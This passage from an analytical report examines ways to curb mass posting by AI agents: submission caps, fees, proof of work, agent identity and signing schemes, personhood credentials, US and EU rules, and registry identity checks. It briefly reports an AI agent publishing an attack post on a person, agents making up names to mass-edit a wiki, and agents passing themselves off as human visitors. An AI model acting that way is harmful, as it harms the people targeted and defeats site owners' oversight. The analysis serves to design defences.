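October's total is a poor test of whether the cap worked, because some 21,000 people could produce it with two papers each. Contaldi (2026) found that two-thirds of the past year's growth in mathematics papers came from more authors, not from a few prolific ones. In September, only 23.5% of mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month. The cap could have held back at most that share, and probably much less, because it did not block anyone's first two papers and co-authors could submit others.

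The cap could also be working without visibly reducing the total. Suppose 200 people had each been sending ten papers a month. Holding them to two a month would remove 1,600 papers, or 4% of September's total, and about one month's growth would hide the difference. arXiv had complained about submitters like these. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that "a relatively small proportion of authors" send many low-quality papers and can delay everyone else's by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). Comparing waiting times before and after October would be a better test of the cap than comparing totals.

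Anyone with willing colleagues can easily get around the rule. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) notes that a paper mill, a business that mass-produces bogus papers, could also rotate its submitters. But new accounts have become harder to get. Since January, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author, whereas Gault reports that an academic email address used to be enough. The endorsement rule may contribute as much to the cap's effect as the limit of two does.

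Avasthi also objects that the cap punishes honest researchers, such as a lab with three papers ready after two years of work. That lab could probably divide the submissions among its members, but someone who works alone can't. However, Contaldi found that single-author papers rose 70% within a year in both mathematics and condensed matter physics, so part of the recent surge comes from people who have no co-author to submit for them.

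### Conferences and books

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allowed each author up to five submissions for its 2027 edition. Its public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. Under that limit, as few as 333 people could have written them all.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) used a simulation to test how strict a conference's submission limit must be to save reviewers much work. Limits like those conferences have adopted saved little. A far stricter rule, under which each lead author submits only the two papers they rate highest, cut submissions by about a quarter. It also excluded about 6% of the papers in the top 3%, because some prolific authors had more than two good ones.

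Amazon set its limit much higher. In September 2023, after complaints about AI-written books, it limited self-publishers to three new titles a day, the *Guardian* reported. One account could still add 1,095 books a year. Amazon said the change would affect very few publishers and that those affected could ask for an exception.

Two years later, Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, examined 558 herbal remedy books that had appeared on Amazon between January and September 2025. It judged 82% of them likely to be AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, and there is no matching figure from before the cap, but the cap is loose enough that a single account could have published all 558 books in 186 days.

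### Wikis and code hosts

Some older limits were designed for trusted software. English-language Wikipedia's bot policy lets an approved bot make a routine edit about every ten seconds, or up to 8,640 a day. GitHub allows 500 content-creating requests an hour, or 12,000 a day, according to its documentation. The AI agent MJ Rathbun probably didn't come near GitHub's limit, and its attack on Scott Shambaugh was a single blog post.

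The wiki incident shows why it matters how a site groups posts when it applies a rate limit. OpenAI's agents made nearly 600 edits a day to DSEwiki, spread over thousands of names. A cap of five posts per account would have blocked only the busier names, and the agents could have kept making up new ones.

A cap on all new accounts combined would have worked better. With a shared limit of 20 edits a day, the agents would have needed a month to make the number of edits they made in one day. The cap would barely have affected honest newcomers, since almost no one else was editing DSEwiki. On Wikipedia, however, one vandal could use up such a limit in minutes and lock out every other newcomer for the day.

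### Charging a fee instead

A fee for each post works even if the site can't tell who is posting, because an operator with 334 accounts pays as much as an operator who posts the same pages from one. Lawford compares a cap with a fee that produces the same number of submissions. Suppose every author has ten papers, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and can rank them correctly. Under a cap of two, the submitted papers have an average quality of

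1 − (2 + 1)/(2 × (10 + 1)) ≈ 0.86

With a fee that deters everyone equally, the average is 0.90. The fee does better because authors can submit more papers when they have an unusually good batch and fewer when they have a bad one.

That advantage disappears if the fee deters some authors much more than others. Someone with a large grant may submit mediocre papers while someone without one holds back good work. In this example, the cap does at least as well as the fee once the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee reaches about 15% of the mean.

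AI makes the fee's unfairness worse. If AI gives everyone more papers to submit, the fee has to rise to keep the number of submissions steady. Suppose half the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the other half. Once each author has eight papers, a fee that holds the average at two submissions per author stops the more sensitive half from submitting at all.

Lawford assumes that authors know which of their papers are best, and cites evidence from a machine learning conference where authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. But the operator of the kettle site would rank pages by profit, so a cap would favor the most profitable pages, which aren't necessarily the most useful. Each author in the model also has a fixed allowance, so the model doesn't cover people who open extra accounts.

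Some venues now charge for submissions. *California Management Review* began doing so in September 2026, after finding that its caps weren't enough. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* describes a scheme at the IEEE Communications Society that charges $100 per submission but waives the fee if none of the paper's authors appears on another submission. The waiver protects occasional authors, but it also gives people a reason to submit under different names.

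### Proof of work

In a proof-of-work scheme, the sender's computer has to solve a puzzle by trying a huge number of possible answers, while the recipient can check the solution almost instantly. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed such a scheme for email in 1992. A few seconds of calculation per message would hardly matter to someone sending ten messages but would seriously burden someone sending a million.

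In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be, first to make spam unprofitable and then to work against spammers who break into other people's computers and solve the puzzles there for free. The two estimates were similar. But records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles that hard would prevent a significant number of honest senders from sending their usual amount of email.

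Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) that a mail system could give easy puzzles to senders with a good reputation and hard ones to the rest. This answers much of the objection, but it makes the scheme depend on reputation. Honest newcomers would start with the hard puzzles, and a spammer who took over a reputable account would get the easy ones.

Web publishing has the same problem. Suppose an hour of processor time costs 2 cents and each page brings a gain of 2 cents. To cancel that gain, the puzzle would have to keep a processor busy for an hour. Someone whose phone is a fifth as fast would have to wait five hours to post a comment.

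STOC's 2027 rules require each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work, which is harder to automate. This seems reasonable for a research paper that took months, but few people would record a video to correct a date on a wiki.

### When the publisher owns the site

The operator of the kettle site can add 10,000 pages in an afternoon without a moderator's approval. A host could impose a cap, but the operator could move to another host or run a server at home. So in practice, the limit has to come from the companies that copy the pages, show them to readers or pay for the advertising.

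Common Crawl collects an average of about 65 pages per domain, so most of the 10,000 pages would probably never reach its archive. Google says it generally shows no more than two pages per site among its top results for a query. Both figures are for a single site or domain, so an operator with five sites could in principle fill all ten places on a results page. The AutoBait network had more than 200 domains.

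A search engine could also limit how many pages of a new site it indexes. If it accepted only 100 of the kettle site's 10,000 pages in the first month, the site would earn $15 instead of $1,500, at the earlier profit of 15 cents a page. The operator could get around this by spreading the pages across 100 domains, if domains were cheap enough. A small museum that had just put 5,000 catalogue entries online would also have to wait for most of them to appear in search results. The search engine could make an exception for sites with links from trusted institutions, which would help the museum more than the kettle site.

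Advertising companies can set limits per payee, which makes it harder for a publisher to get around them by buying more domains. *DeGenTWeb* traced 18 of one publisher's sites to a single advertising account. That publisher would get 18 allowances under a per-site limit but only one under a per-payee limit.

An advertising company could also hold a new payee's earnings for longer than abusive sites usually last, and keep the money if it found abuse. That would reduce the gain per page without anyone having to count pages. Honest publishers would eventually get paid, but those who needed the money to cover their first months' costs might not be able to wait.

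## Agent identity: what the proposed checks would prove

A limit on how much one person may post works only if the site can tell people apart, and most sites can't. Several groups have proposed ways for agents to identify themselves. But people use the word "identity" for at least five different things, and a check that proves one may not prove any of the others.

### Five things called identity

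| What a check could establish | An example that has this but not the next |
|---|---|
| A stable name | A program that calls itself Googlebot on every visit |
| Proof that a message comes from the name's holder | A bot with a valid signature, whose owner bought its domain under a false name |
| A link to an accountable operator | A registered company that runs 500 agents |
| A unique human behind the account | Someone who types posts on Moltbook by hand and signs them as an agent |
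| A language model taking part | |

Many sites admit Googlebot, Google's crawler, while blocking others. Google's Gary Illyes said in an interview that anyone can impersonate Googlebot in about 30 seconds by changing the name their program sends (Schwartz, 2026, *Gary Illyes From Google*). The names that OpenAI's agents chose for themselves on DSEwiki were just as easy to fake.

An accountable operator is a person or company that others can find and hold responsible, so an operator link doesn't imply one human per agent. An agent that passes the check in one row may still fail the check in another. For example, a spam agent could easily prove that it runs on a language model while its operator stays hidden.

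### Signing a web request

Web Bot Auth identifies bots by signatures instead of names that anyone can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare and Google, and are developing the draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

The agent's developer creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address. Each time the agent contacts a site, it sends a signature made with the private key, a note of what the signature covers and when it expires, and the address of the public key. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the site can treat the web address as the agent's name and use it to log, limit or block the agent. The developer can change keys without losing the name, because the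 address stays the same.

This proves that the request came from somebody who holds a key published at that address. According to the draft, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or whether the agent is benign. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent that, since they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents.

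Web Bot Auth proves even less about what an agent posts. The signature must cover the site's name but needn't cover the page or the text. Someone who intercepted a signed request could therefore reuse the signature on the same site, with different text, until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. It leaves the text out by default because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A wiki that wants proof of who sent a particular edit would need the agent to sign a hash of the text as well.

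### Tying an agent to its user

A signature from ChatGPT's agent identifies OpenAI's product but not the customer using it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* distinguishes a crawler, which works for the company that owns it, from an agent booking a flight, which works for the traveller.

Delegated credentials are meant to fill that gap. The user logs in to a service that can vouch for them and approves a list of actions the agent may take. The service then issues a signed token that records these permissions and when they expire. The agent shows the token to the site, which checks the signature and whether the requested action is on the list. OAuth, the standard that lets an app add events to your calendar without learning your password, already works roughly like this.

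The method is harder to apply when one agent passes work to another. Suppose Alice lets an agent edit her blog, and it asks a second agent to supply the pictures. The second agent should be able to upload pictures but not delete posts. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that each step should narrow the permissions. They found that OAuth handles a single step well, but that no standard in use can verify a longer chain.

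A token also shows only that Alice authorised the agent, not that she read what it posted. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had given it accounts and told it to blog, so a token would probably have been valid for its attack on Scott Shambaugh. If the token had named the operator, Shambaugh could have learned whom to hold responsible.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes a broader scheme in which each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, would have its own ID, much as each aircraft has its own registration. The company deploying the system would attach the ID and link it to information that others could look up, such as safety certifications and whom to contact if something goes wrong. The DSEwiki moderator had no such contact. But the scheme depends on the deployer, and someone running an open model at home could leave out the ID or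 make one up.

It is also unclear what should count as the same agent over time. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models, and the agent could edit the file that set its personality. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions, tools and credentials can change, so its ID may stay the same while its behaviour changes completely.

### Proving that a person or a model is there

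*Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler and colleagues, describes credentials that let people prove they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. The person stores the credential on a device. When they join a website, the device sends a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid credential, and a pseudonym that works only on that site. The site can recognise the person when they return, but it can't learn their name or link them to their accounts on other sites, even with the issuer's help.

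A site that allowed one account per personhood credential would make it much harder for an operator to pose as 334 people, as in the earlier rate-limit example, because the operator would need to borrow or buy 333 more credentials. But a credential holder could still give the account to an agent, and Adler and colleagues expected people to use credentials to vouch for their AI assistants. A credential therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the post. It also doesn't identify an accountable operator, because the scheme deliberately hides the holder's name.

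*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes the opposite test, meant to let sites built for agents keep out simple scripts, which can submit junk without the cost of running a language model. A signature can't keep them out, because a script can sign with an agent's key.

In one proposed test, the site keeps a private collection of story templates with blanks for names and numbers. It fills the blanks at random, writes a question about the story and calculates the answer. The visitor receives only the story and the question, so it has to understand the text to answer. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the challenges correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens.

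The test wouldn't deter a content farm that already uses language models. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a challenge costs about a sixth of a cent, or 3% of the five cents the kettle site spends on a page. A correct answer also doesn't show that a model chose or wrote the post that follows. A script could send the question to a chatbot and then post prepared text, and a person on Moltbook could do the same by copying and pasting.

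### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that only ChatGPT's signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses that sites could check. Six instead sent a name like the Chrome browser's and connected from home or local addresses, so that their visits looked like a person's.

The index came out in February 2026, so adoption may have grown since. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that Google signs some of its agent's requests. Large networks that sit between websites and their visitors, including Cloudflare and Akamai, can already check signatures, so many site owners wouldn't have to build anything themselves.

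Delegated credentials are common in ordinary software but less common for agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, which makes it hard to tell which agent did what. World, a company that scans people's irises, has issued something close to a personhood credential to millions of people, by its own count. IDs for individual AI instances and proof-of-agentness are still mostly research proposals.

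Sites can also look for agents that don't identify themselves. For *FP-Agent* (2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria recorded how seven browsing agents and 56 students used a test website. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse towards it. The researchers' classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's system detected one. Such methods can suggest which product is visiting, but not who is using it. Wang and colleagues also warn that future agents may behave more like people.

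### A signed visitor can run an unsigned site

Most of these schemes identify an agent when it visits or posts on someone else's site. They don't show who runs a self-hosted page.

When the kettle site's agent posts on a forum, the forum can refuse the post unless it carries a signature, a token or a proof of personhood. When someone reads the kettle site, however, the reader's browser makes the request and the site answers it. Web Bot Auth signs the agent's requests, so it adds nothing to the page the reader receives. The browser can confirm only that it has reached whoever controls the domain name. The agent could sign every request it makes to other people's sites and still publish 10,000 anonymous pages on its own site.

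The companies that help put the site online would therefore have to check the operator. Each of the five checkpoints could verify something different.

| Checkpoint | What it could verify | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Who bought the domain | Who writes the pages |
| Host | Who pays for the account, and whether software uploads the pages | Whether a person approved them |
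| Platform | Who controls an account, which signed agent uses it, and whether a unique person opened it | What the same operator publishes elsewhere |
| Advertising payee check | The legal identity of whoever collects the money | Who runs pages that carry no advertising |
| Model provider | Which customer ordered the text | Where the customer published it |

Although every domain has a buyer, checking buyers' identities at the registrar would not always identify spammers. The spam network in the Slovak web archive used two domains belonging to Google, so checking who had bought them would have led to Google.

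None of the five, on its own, could reliably recognise an agent publisher. A host can see that software uploaded a page but not whether a person read it first. A model provider may have a record of the agent choosing the topic, but it might not know that the text went online. Combining their records would identify agent publishers much more reliably, but it would require companies to share information about customers who have done nothing wrong.

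### Why cheap names are a problem

Two results from before the current AI wave explain why a stable name isn't enough. The computer scientist John Douceur named the Sybil attack in 2002 and analysed whether a network could prevent it without a central authority to issue identities.

Suppose each newcomer must solve a puzzle that the slowest computer used by an honest participant can just finish in a minute. An attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and pass as 1,000 newcomers. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present at least ρ identities, rounded down. The network also has to test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can finish one puzzle and start the next under another name, with no limit on the total.

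Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one attacker from creating many identities. If q members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who already has q identities can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

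Web Bot Auth relies on a central system, since its names are web addresses and ICANN coordinates the domain names they use. But that system doesn't limit each person to one name. A domain's owner can create subdomains for free, and each can serve as a separate name under the draft. Sites could group subdomains by the domain they belong to, but anyone can buy another domain for a few dollars.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, examines how freely replaceable names harm honest people. In its model, strangers meet repeatedly and can either cooperate or cheat. If someone can cheat and return under a new name, a bad reputation is no punishment. Established members therefore have to treat newcomers badly until the newcomers have "paid their dues". Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement can do substantially better while names are free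 to replace.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let g be the gain from cheating once, c the price of a new name, and d what a newcomer loses during a period of distrust. Cheating doesn't pay if

c + d ≥ g

Suppose cheating earns $20 and a new name costs $5. Newcomers must then lose at least $15 each while they prove themselves. If 90 of 100 newcomers are honest, those 90 lose at least $1,350 in total because of the other ten. If new names become free, they lose at least $1,800.

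Friedman and Resnick suggested charging an entry fee or giving each person a single free pseudonym that they can't replace. With a permanent pseudonym, a cheater loses all future benefit from a good reputation, so honest newcomers no longer have to put up with distrust until they prove themselves. A personhood credential could provide such a pseudonym if a site allowed only one per person and never reset it.

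Agents make both problems worse. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can register identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. Agents can also make each identity look like a different person. Someone running 100 fake accounts by hand has to remember what each one has said, whereas an agent can keep notes and reply from all of them.

Agents can also build a good record cheaply. Suppose a wiki trusts an account after 50 useful edits. At five minutes an edit, that takes a volunteer more than four hours. At five cents an edit, an agent can do it for $2.50. If the wiki demands more edits to keep agents out, honest newcomers are likely to give up first. A waiting period is harder to get around with money, but an operator can have 1,000 accounts waiting at once.

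A good reputation may also be weaker evidence about an agent than about a person. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who builds an agent's reputation and then secretly replaces the model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour with its past record, which could catch a sudden change but might also flag a legitimate upgrade.

### The AI AGENT Act

On 29 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*. Its main purpose is to let people use their chosen agents on online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, which would have to give those agents access on fair terms.

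In return, agent providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC could let them register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. Agents would have to keep records of their actions for their users. The FTC could remove providers that broke the rules, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers. People who run agents only for themselves count as providers, so a hobbyist using OpenClaw on a large social network would also have to register.

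Warner's draft bill requires the FTC to make sure that an agent's request on a user's behalf is verifiable and that the user can withdraw permission. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity, but the draft doesn't state this outright. Rules written under it might well require that link, or they could let a provider confirm that a user had authorised the agent without naming that user to the platform.

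The draft wouldn't apply to an agent publishing on its own site. It covers only agents that deal with a large platform on a user's behalf, and the kettle site and DSEwiki are both far too small. It would cover an agent that posted the same article to an account on a large enough social network.

Registration would give honest providers a better incentive than most labelling rules do. But in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Goodman, a law professor, doubts that the technology exists to produce reliable records of why an agent acted. She also warns that the FTC has become less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. That matters if the agency decides which agents may use the largest platforms.

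### Rules outside the United States

The EU's guidance that agents should disclose whom they act for isn't binding. The EU is also introducing digital identity wallets, but Otsuka and colleagues note that these were designed for citizens, not agents. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive is more relevant to self-hosted pages. It requires registrars to have procedures for verifying domain buyers' details, though a working email address may be enough to pass.

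China comes closer to identifying the publisher. Anyone hosting a website on the mainland must register it with the authorities through the hosting company, using real identity details. The rule applies whether a person or an agent writes the site, but not to sites hosted abroad. Otsuka and colleagues also list draft Chinese rules on virtual humans that would ban bypassing authentication.

Estonia plans to issue IDs for agents. Its residents can already sign documents with state-issued digital identities, so Estonia could link an agent to a known person more easily than most countries could. Operators abroad may be harder to include.

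### What identification would cost

Web Bot Auth is voluntary, so a spam agent can stop signing its requests and pose as a person. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature isn't evidence of anything, because most web requests have none. A site that wants to force agents to identify themselves therefore has to ask everyone else to prove they are human, and much of that burden would fall on ordinary visitors, including people who have never used an agent.

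Identity checks also threaten anonymity. Someone exposing a corrupt employer may have good reason to publish documents anonymously through an agent. The Web Bot Auth draft recommends keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person could be used to track them. This makes the signatures safer to use but less helpful for finding an individual operator.

Records of operators' identities can also leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at one of its contractors might have exposed government ID photos that about 70,000 users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. A similar breach at a registry of agents could reveal who runs each one, and there would be no way to make those people anonymous again.

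*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for bots to authenticate without revealing their operators to every site. An organisation called an anchor vets the bot's operator and issues a credential. The bot then proves to a site that it holds a credential from that anchor, without revealing which credential it is. The site can limit the number of requests per credential.

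The scheme protects privacy because the site can't connect two visits by the same bot, but this also means the site can't use the credential to block a bot that behaved badly. If registration is easy, an operator can also exceed the limit by obtaining several credentials. The anchor therefore still has to keep people from registering repeatedly, which is the problem Douceur described.

Anchors could also become gatekeepers. Rescorla and Barnes want few anchors, or at least few different sets of requirements, so that bots don't need a new credential for every site. A small site can't run its own anchor, because bots wouldn't bother to register with it, but a company that serves many websites could. Web Bot Auth avoids this at first, since anyone with a domain can publish a key. But if sites admit only the bots they already know, a new search engine could be locked out even if its signatures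 are valid. Google and Cloudflare would have much less trouble getting their agents accepted.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, much as they can choose their own browser. Otherwise, platforms could block rival agents in the name of security and push users towards their own. Restrictions should address concrete harms and go no further than necessary.

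They think agents should disclose who they are and whom they act for, and that platforms should disclose which agents they block and why. Where a person could have visited anonymously, the agent should be able to show that someone authorised it without naming that person.

The comparison between an agent and a browser is convincing when someone wants help reading a page or cancelling a subscription. It is weaker for publishing, because a browser doesn't write 1,000 posts unattended. Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud and the protection of some human-only forums as possible grounds for restriction. A volunteer wiki could reasonably add the time its editors spend checking machine-written edits. It could let agents read without naming an operator and ask for an accountable one only when they want to edit.

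## Whether identity requirements reduce abuse or move it elsewhere

A wiki that requires every agent to have an accountable operator may get fewer bad edits, but the people behind those edits may have moved to a wiki without this requirement. This is called displacement, when a measure moves abuse instead of ending it. A spammer can move to another site or registrar (displacement by place), switch from posting comments to hacking old articles (by method), or stay on the same site and use someone else's name (by identity).

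A simple ratio describes how much of the abuse has moved:

displacement ratio = rise in abuse elsewhere / fall in abuse where the rule applies

Suppose a forum starts checking identities and its spam falls from 1,000 posts a week to 200, while similar forums get 600 more between them. The share of the missing spam that moved is 600/800, or 0.75, and the check has prevented the other 200 posts a week. The count of what moved has to include abuse that uses other methods or false identities, or the share will look too low.

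It is hard to measure how much of the rise elsewhere the check caused, because some of it might have happened anyway. If the other forums would have received 200 of those 600 extra posts without the check, the check caused only 400 and the ratio is 0.5. The ratio also counts every post equally, although spam does less harm on a forum with ten readers than on one with ten thousand.

The argument that identity rules only displace abuse has four premises:

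- Another venue is open.
- Switching to it is cheap.
- The payoff follows the abuser there.
- Abusers can buy or borrow identities.

Abuse can move to another place only if the venue is open, the switch is cheap and the payoff follows. Borrowed identities are enough by themselves, because someone who can pass the check has no need to move. So an operator gives up only when the gain from the abuse is smaller than both of these:

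cost of moving + income lost by moving

cost of a borrowed identity

Suppose the kettle site stands to earn $1,500 when its registrar starts asking for passports. Moving to another registrar would cost $20, plus $200 in lost income while search engines find the new site. Borrowing a passport would cost $100, so the operator borrows one. If a stricter check raised the price of a usable passport to $5,000, the operator would move for $220 instead. An even stricter check would achieve nothing unless moving also became harder.

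### China's paper forms and the move to .ru

For much of 2007 and 2008, China's domain registry, CNNIC, offered .cn names for one yuan, or about 10 to 15 US cents. Spammers bought them in bulk and abandoned them once they were blacklisted. On 14 December 2009, CNNIC began requiring paper documents, which it would validate, and it limited registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars. The lowest reported price also rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

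In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues used spam traps, a blacklist and the registration dates of 1,000 sampled names to track what spammers did next. New .cn registrations almost disappeared within days. By mid-January the spammers were registering Russian .ru names about as fast as they had once registered .cn names. They kept advertising their old .cn sites for six weeks, apparently using stockpiled names, and then switched to .ru within a week. The total volume of spam didn't change, so the displacement ratio was close to 1.

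Krebs on Security (2010) reported similar evidence from another set of spam traps. One day's catch included more than 1,870 recently registered pharmacy sites, of which 1,366 were under .ru and only 18 under .cn.

This is strong evidence that spammers moved elsewhere but weaker evidence that identity checks were the reason, because the price rose at the same time. A thousand names that had cost at most $150 now cost about $10,000, and that alone might have driven spammers away. Registrations had also begun to fall before CNNIC announced the change, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some spammers had inside knowledge of it.

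The case fits the displacement argument closely. Russia's registry was open, its names were cheap, and someone clicking on an advertisement for pills presumably didn't care how the address ended. Spammers could move there easily, so they had no need to forge papers. Russia was going to ask for passports or company documents too from 1 April 2010, and the experts Krebs on Security interviewed expected the spammers to move again.

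The .cn identity check has also not kept abusers out permanently. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) lists .cn among the most abused endings even though the check is still required. ICANN attributes the difference between .cn and better-protected endings to how well registries carry out their checks and to wider conditions. Human rights and privacy groups objected to the 2009 rule as a way for the Chinese government to keep tight control of its citizens online.

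### The pharmacy names at eNom

In September 2010 eNom, a large registrar owned by the content farm company Demand Media, agreed to act against illegal online pharmacies reported by LegitScript, a pharmacy verification service. The agreement led to takedowns of existing sites and didn't involve a new identity check, but it shows how much owners will do to keep a domain name.

Liu and colleagues traced 1,223 domain names at the registrar eNom that led to pharmacies and had appeared in spam that autumn. By late January, eNom had put 825 of them on hold, which takes a site offline. The owners had moved 151 to other registrars. A hundred of those went to the same registrar within three days, all from one pharmacy programme that probably wanted to move them before eNom put them on hold. Another 190 were still active at eNom, and 57 had dropped out of the .com listings.

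Owners rescued only about one name in eight. The researchers suspect that owners saved the names they had invested in, for example by building up a search ranking, and let the rest go because a new name cost so little. A ratio based on transfers is therefore misleading, since an owner who lost a name at eNom could register a different one elsewhere the same day. eNom also had only 9% of the 14,286 pharmacy names in the study.

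Most of the holds also came late, on 22 December, at least seven weeks after the spam that advertised those names. An earlier study of one spam network found that names stayed in use for less than six days on average, so spammers had probably already made most of the money they would ever make from many of the 825.

### Danish web shops

Denmark's registry reports a much larger effect. In November 2017 an analysis for DIFO, which is responsible for .dk, identified 3,075 suspected scam shops, or 6.73% of all active .dk web shops. The registry's Danish customers then had to confirm their identity with NemID, the national digital identity, while foreign customers went through a risk assessment. According to DIFO's *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone*, 475 suspected scam shops remained by the end of March 2018. DIFO then tightened the checks on foreign customers, and its *More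 than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* puts the later total at about 50, or 0.12% of .dk shops.

Unlike CNNIC, which left existing names working, DIFO shut down names whose owners couldn't or wouldn't identify themselves, so a stockpile of existing names was no help to abusers. A national login is also harder to fake than a scanned document, though it covers only Danish customers.

These are the registry's own figures, and they count shops that an analyst suspected of being scams. DIFO reports how far abuse fell under .dk but gives no count of the scam shops that reopened under other endings, so the ratio can't be calculated from its figures. The ratio would be about 0.5 if the operators had reopened 1,500 of the roughly 3,000 missing shops under .com, and 1 if they had reopened all of them. DIFO's figures would be the same in either case.

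There is some reason to expect a ratio below 1. Danish shoppers may take a .dk address as a sign of a local business, so the same shop might sell less from a .com address. Some shops would then no longer cover their costs.

However, much fraud doesn't use a .dk name. Punktum dk's *The .dk domain remains one of the world's most secure* (2026) reports that .dk accounted for only 7 of more than 3,500 names on the telecom industry's block lists. The registry presents this as proof of its security, which is partly fair, but it also means that the people behind the other names found other endings that worked. A fake parcel notice sent by text message may need a local address less than a shop does, so the block lists don't show whether scam shops moved to other endings. A better test would count scam shops written in Danish under every ending, before and after the check was introduced.

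### Comparing registrars at one moment

The largest study of what attracts abusers to a registrar is about phishing, in which a site imitates a trusted business to steal passwords or money. For *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) collected 14,474 domain names registered for phishing and about 15,400 harmless ones. They recorded what each registrar charged, offered and checked, and modelled how many phishing names each combination of registrar and domain ending attracted.

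| Feature of the registrar or ending | Associated difference in phishing names |
|---|---|
| Registration restrictions | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Programming interface for registering names or opening accounts | 401% more |
| Price lower by $1 | 6.6% more |
| Discount larger by $1 | 49% more |

In the study's detailed results, the 49% figure applies only to discounts, although the abstract gives it for any reduction in fees. A discount that is $3 larger is associated with more than three times as many phishing names, while a price that is $3 lower is associated with about 21% more.

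These figures compare registrars with one another, so they can't separate deterrence from displacement. Suppose two identical registrars have 100 phishing names each. One adds an identity check, and 46 of its names move to the other. The strict registrar now has 54 phishing names and the lax one has 146, so the strict one has 63% fewer even though the total is still 200.

The 63% also covers restrictions other than identity checks. *INFERMAL*, a talk by Tajalizadehkhoob on the same research, lists requirements for a local presence or membership of a profession among them. ICANN, which funded the study, cautions that the figures are correlations and would change if the model included other factors.

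In the study's second model, which compares phishing names with harmless ones, restrictions lower the odds that a name is malicious by only 19%. If restrictions had cut phishing by 63% without affecting honest registrations, those odds should also have fallen by 63%. Taken at face value, the two results imply that restricted combinations also have about 54% fewer harmless names. This comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it casts some doubt on the lead author's statement, in Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, that such measures don't seem to deter legitimate customers.

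Nosyk and colleagues expect that if every registry adopted strict checks, criminals might turn to stolen identities or hack legitimate sites because they could no longer move to a registry with weaker checks. At present, they clearly can still move. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape 2025* shows malicious registrations at one Hong Kong registrar rising from 14,324 to 93,869 in a year, and at another registrar from 12,315 to 75,550. Phishing was growing overall, so stricter checks at competitors may not have caused these increases, but the increases show how quickly a registrar can take on new abuse.

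The result for programming interfaces is the most relevant to agents, since these interfaces let software buy domain names without anyone filling in a form. ICANN suggests giving access only to customers the registrar has vetted. That would slow a simple script more than an agent, which can use a browser to fill in the ordinary form. The phishing names in the study date from August 2023 to January 2024, before agents that could do this were in wide use.

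### The price of a verified phone number

Many platforms use a phone number as a cheap substitute for proof of identity, so phone checks are a good test of whether abusers can buy their way past an identity requirement. For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, Thomas et al. (2014) bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts on the black market and studied 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse.

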